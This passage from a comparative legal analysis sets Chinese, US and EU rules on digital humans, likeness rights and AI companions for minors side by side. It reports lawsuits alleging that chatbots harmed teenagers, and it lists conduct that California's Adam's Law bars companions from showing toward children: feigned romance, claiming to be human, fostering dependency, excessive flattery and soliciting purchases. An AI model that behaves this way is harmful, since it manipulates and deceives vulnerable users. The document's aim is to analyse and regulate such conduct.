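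The burden falls mainly on companies whose products combine several features, especially small companies, because they have to work out which definitions apply before they can begin to comply. The rules also leave gaps. For example, the duty to help a suicidal user would not bind a company whose virtual girlfriend is played by an actor in a motion-capture suit, because the Measures cover only AI and the draft would only encourage such help.

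A single AI law could establish one filing and one assessment for all the special rules, though those rules would still be needed. Zhi wants to move the filing and assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, which would also give them more authority. Dai wants legislation to focus on who decides what and by which procedure. Both proposals would still let the CAC write detailed rules for new products.

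The CAC could reduce the duplication without waiting for that law. The ethics measures already waive a repeat expert review if ethics was a condition of an earlier filing or approval. Similarly, the final digital human rules could accept an earlier security assessment for the risks it covered and require the company to add only what is new, such as proof that the star agreed to the use of his face.

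## How US and EU law treat the same problems

Neither the US nor the EU has a law specifically on digital humans. A company that offers avatars in either place must follow separate rules on chatbots, advertising, publicity rights, data protection and sexual images, many of which vary by state in the US. Few of these rules depend on whether the product looks human, which is the main test of whether the Chinese draft applies.

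### Telling people that a figure is artificial

The EU's disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on AI, and have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that amendments adopted in July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 or later, but left the disclosure rules almost unchanged. Providers whose AI talks directly to people must tell them they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate media must give the output a mark that software can detect, much like China's hidden label. Businesses that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did so.

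The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Content that entered circulation before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt.

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. Read literally, this leaves out a recorded clip in which an invented face praises a cream, because the face resembles nobody. The clip would need the hidden mark but perhaps no visible notice, whereas China's draft would require a sign throughout. If the same figure answered viewers live, the Act's rule on AI systems that talk to people would apply. That rule requires a notice no later than a person's first contact with the system, so a livestream that new shoppers join every minute may need a nearly constant sign.

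California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. An obvious cartoon therefore needs no notice for adults, but the operator must always tell users it knows are minors that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts the two among the first laws of their kind.

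New York also has a law on "synthetic performers", which comes closest to the draft's rule for sales avatars. Since June 2026, advertisers have had to disclose any computer-made performer that gives the impression of a human one, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law covers software other than generative AI, so it could apply to some animated figures that the AI Act does not cover. But it excludes performers recognisable as a specific real person, so a New York advert would need the notice if it used the invented Fang Taozi but not if it used the digital Luo Yonghao. Legislators presumably left copies of real people to the laws on likeness, but those laws protect the person copied, who may have consented to the copy, and do little for viewers.

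### Copying a living person

American states protect a person's likeness mainly through the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Tennessee extended its version to AI copies of voices with the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. The act also makes it unlawful to distribute a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of a particular person's voice or likeness. The seller of a program that imitates a particular singer could therefore be liable even if a customer made the recording.

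Congress is considering a national version, the NO FAKES Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, with exemptions for parody, news and documentaries. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised copies could owe up to $750,000 per copy.

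Two details of the bill address problems that the Chinese draft leaves open. An amendment limits liability when a deepfake resembles someone who isn't famous by chance, such as a schoolteacher in Chengdu whose face a generator happens to reproduce. The bill also lets people contest a mistaken removal, which would help a brand whose rival files a false complaint before a shopping festival. NetChoice, a lobby group for internet companies, told Roll Call that this procedure is unworkable and that the penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful content. The concern about penalties seems right whatever the procedure, because a platform risks a large penalty for leaving a clip up and very little for taking it down.

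A federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, already makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The EU has no likeness right of its own. The July amendments expressly leave remedies for a person's image, privacy and dignity to national law. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed one of the broadest such rights, against realistic digital imitations of anyone's body, face or voice, and planned for it to start on 31 March 2026. EU data protection law also applies, but it is less strict about modelling a person than China's draft would be. It gives biometric data special protection only when someone processes the data to identify a person uniquely, and a company that builds an avatar wants to imitate the actor, not identify him. The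 company still needs a legal ground for using the actor's data, but it need not be consent.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that EU law mainly dealt with the spread of sexual deepfakes and hardly with their creation. The July amendments address creation by banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers audio as well as pictures, but excludes cartoonish depictions. Providers break it if they sell a system intended for this purpose, or if their system foreseeably produces such material and they have not taken reasonable precautions.

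The draft would let a performer withdraw consent during a contract, whereas American law generally holds her to a valid licence. California instead regulates how licences are agreed. Since 2025, a clause letting a company replace a performer's own work with a digital copy has been unenforceable there if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union represented her. The American approach gives investors more certainty, but it doesn't help a performer who understood the contract and later changes her mind.

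### Copying the dead

California protects a person's likeness for 70 years after death, and New York for 40. Both states treat the right as property, so heirs can sell licences. Chinese law leaves it unclear whether heirs can do this. California also sets minimum damages of $10,000 for using a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording without permission.

These statutes cover only people whose identity had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died. They probably would not have covered Yao, the centenarian whose photograph a Chinese shop used to sell its goods. His children could sue in Beijing because Chinese law also protects the dignity of ordinary people. A film star's estate would be better protected in California, because the right there doesn't end when her last grandchild dies.

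EU data protection law doesn't cover the dead, so their protection depends on the country. Germany requires relatives' consent to publish a person's picture in the first ten years after their death. Denmark has proposed protecting people against digital imitations until 50 years after they die.

### Companions for minors

Deaths and lawsuits have driven the American rules. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its characters and killed himself. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI in 2025 over his suicide. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe'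 chatbot behavior with kids*).

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These rules still allow a chatbot to act as a minor's virtual boyfriend if the content is not sexually explicit. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have gone much further by barring operators from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a complete ban.

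He signed a compromise, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, it passed by 39 votes to 0 in one chamber and 64 to 4 in the other. OpenAI supported it too, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, noted. The act's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from

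- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child,
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion,
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support,
- flattering the child out of proportion, or
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

By default, children get one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this.

China's draft rules ban roles such as partner and relative, while California's Adam's Law restricts behaviour. Adam's Law therefore deals better with a company that renames a virtual boyfriend "best friend", and it allows a virtual human to play a grandmother in a bedtime story. But it requires only "reasonable measures", which is a weaker duty than a ban, and a company can argue that its filter was good even though it missed one romantic message.

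Adam's Law also handles emergencies more carefully than the Human-like Interaction Measures. Lecher reported that it requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the law's text, however, an operator facing a credible and imminent threat may instead connect the child directly to a crisis line, and it should not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. The Chinese measures have no such exception for a user whose emergency contact is the person hurting her.

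Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when new Californian statutes normally take effect, but its own main duties do not begin until 1 July. For those six months, California may have fewer rules for AI companions used by children than it has now, although the general duties on disclosure and suicide prevention will continue.

New York's newest chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, including pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes an exemption for customer service that applies only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics.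 The law could therefore cover a shop's sales avatar that also discusses customers' personal lives.

Unlike China, both states try to establish users' ages without relying on identity documents. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York makes companies offer a way to prove age without government identification and delete the age data afterwards. In California, a phone's operating system will tell the app which age bracket the user belongs to. This protects privacy well because the app never learns the user's name, but it depends on the age entered when the phone was set up, and a child who set up the phone herself could have lied.

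Congress is considering several bills but has not agreed on one. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a narrower proposal against romantic conversations between chatbots and children, and Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) covers another on safety, privacy and parental control. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety in June, but that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four bills of its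 own and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

The EU doesn't specifically ban virtual partners for minors. The AI Act forbids systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, which would cover only the worst companions. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, but its resolution isn't binding. Duan and colleagues note that some members of the Parliament also want to classify companions as high-risk AI.

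### Who can act, and what it costs

American law relies much more on victims to sue. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law is narrower. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

| Rule | Who can act | Highest amount |
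|---|---|---|
| Article 24 of the Chinese draft | Regulators | 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) |
| SB 243 | Injured people | No cap on actual damages |
| Adam's Law | Public prosecutors; harmed children and parents | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation; no cap on actual damages |
| New York's 2026 chatbot law | State attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
| AI Act, disclosure | National authorities; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
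| AI Act, banned practices | The same | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A single intentional violation affecting 2,000 children could cost a company $30 million under Adam's Law, about a thousand times the draft's highest fine. This comparison somewhat overstates how much harsher California's penalties are, since Chinese regulators can also impose much higher fines under other statutes and suspend a service without going to court. Levy reports that New York's attorney general can also seek a shutdown and the destruction of data.

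Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which may show whether they knew that a product was hurting children. Duan and colleagues explain that the court in the Florida case refused at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as automatically protected speech, and allowed product liability claims over the app's design. The legal question remains open because the parties later settled and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Families in the EU will soon have a similar route, because new product liability rules cover software and medically recognised psychological harm for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. European regulators have also acted without waiting for AI law. Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages.

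No American or EU rule requires a company to file a chatbot's algorithm with the government on the grounds that the chatbot might influence public opinion. But Adam's Law will require a risk assessment before a new companion becomes available, starting in July 2027, and independent audits from 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. Ma has asked for this kind of distinction in the Chinese draft, although in Adam's Law it also gives the later deadline to small companion apps that may be riskier than a large chatbot.

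### One virtual boyfriend under three systems

Suppose a start-up builds a photorealistic virtual boyfriend from a film actor's interviews without asking the actor. The start-up says clearly that the boyfriend is AI. In December 2026, a 16-year-old girl signs up with her real age and starts a romantic but not sexual relationship with it.

| | China | US (California) | EU (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
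| Copying the actor | Unlawful under the Civil Code; the draft would add a duty to obtain separate consent | Unlawful under the right of publicity | Unlawful under national image rights, and probably under data protection law |
| Romance with a 16-year-old | Banned since July 2026 | Not banned in itself until July 2027 | No specific ban |
| Who can act | The actor; regulators | The actor now; prosecutors and her family from July 2027 over the romance | The actor; data protection and AI authorities |
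| Main sanctions | Apology, damages, removal of the app; fines up to 200,000 yuan | Damages and the company's profits; later, penalties per child | Injunction and damages; data protection fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |

The actor has a strong claim everywhere. In California the start-up might argue that the boyfriend is a creative work, but in 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a similar defence from a company that had put realistic avatars of college football players in a video game. The actor's biggest problem may be finding out about the boyfriend, since he is unlikely to use the app. In Germany he could also complain to a data protection authority, which can investigate at no cost to him.

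The girl's position varies far more. Chinese regulators could act immediately, even if she was happy and unharmed. In California, the start-up currently has to remind her to take breaks, and her parents could sue only if they showed an injury from a violation of SB 243. If she lived in New York, the attorney general could probably act from 1 January, because a boyfriend designed to keep her coming back is likely to build emotional dependency. In Germany, the authorities would have to prove that significant harm was likely before they could use the AI Act's ban on exploiting her age. She is also old enough there to consent to an online service's use of her data without her parents' approval.

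If the virtual boyfriend undressed, or described sex in the actor's voice, the EU's new ban would apply unless the start-up had taken reasonable precautions. The start-up would then risk the AI Act's highest fines for what it did to the actor, regardless of how it treated the girl. In China, the bans on obscenity would cover the material. California's SB 243 would also require reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

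### Political speech

The clearest difference is in political content. The draft would forbid digital humans to incite subversion or contradict the official view of history. An American government could not ban an avatar on either ground, because the First Amendment protects political speech outside narrow categories such as incitement to imminent violence. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes for this reason. The comedian who makes a digital county official fall asleep while making a promise would be fairly safe in the US, and the NO FAKES bill would exempt his parody from its likeness right.

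European governments can restrict more speech. Several ban Holocaust denial, and an avatar that denied the Holocaust in Germany could expose its operator to prosecution. But courts can check whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate. Accordingly, the July amendments include a lengthy explanation of why banning sexual deepfakes is a justified limit on free expression. Chinese rules also try to shape a model's output through its training. According to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), the first draft of the Human-like Interaction Measures would have required training data to conform to core socialist values and traditional culture.

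US protection of speech makes it harder to protect children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld age checks for pornographic websites, but a virtual boyfriend that only tells a girl it misses her isn't pornographic. Companies could therefore challenge the new rules on romance and flattery, and courts might decide that the rules restrict lawful speech. California's limits on advertising and on the sale of children's data look safer, since they don't concern what the companion says about love. President Donald Trump has also warned states not to regulate AI.

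### Which approach protects people better?

The best argument for the Chinese approach is that a regulator can stop a virtual boyfriend before it harms a girl, and her family doesn't need a lawyer. Because a single text would apply to all visible digital humans, it would also cover virtual partners played by motion-capture actors, which SB 243 and the AI Act miss because they aren't AI. An ordinary person whose face appears in an advert could complain to an authority that already knows which company made the figure, if that company has filed.

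An American lawyer could object that this protection depends on whether the regulator wants to act. People copied by a Chinese company may get little help if the company is politically well connected or if they have criticised the government. In the US, a family can sue even if every official would rather it didn't. Chinese regulators can also use their powers to remove fake doctors against satirists.

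But private lawsuits mostly help people who have money, evidence or a famous face. Under the American patchwork, a girl's rights also depend on which state she lives in. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork would burden companies without protecting children well. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank in Washington, favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age checks and blanket bans. Parental controls work less well for children whose parents don't know they have an AI companion. McQue also reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted from state laws. Open-ended definitions like New York's make that harder.

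The EU combines high fines with independent courts, which probably works well for the actor. It offers the girl less than either China or New York will in January, and a photorealistic salesman who resembles no real person may not need a visible label.

Some features would be easy to borrow. China could adopt California's exception for dangerous parents and the NO FAKES bill's procedure for contesting removals without giving up its ban on virtual partners. American states could require a visible label on realistic copies of real people in adverts, which New York's law does not currently cover.

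Very little evidence shows which system leaves people safer. No published study compares fraud, stolen likenesses or harm to teenagers under the three systems, and China's draft is not in force. New York and California may soon provide a test, because their main rules for minors start six months apart. Researchers could survey teenagers in both states before January and again in June, asking how often they use companions, how they sleep and whether they see friends. The survey could also show whether New York's teenagers had moved to unregulated apps.
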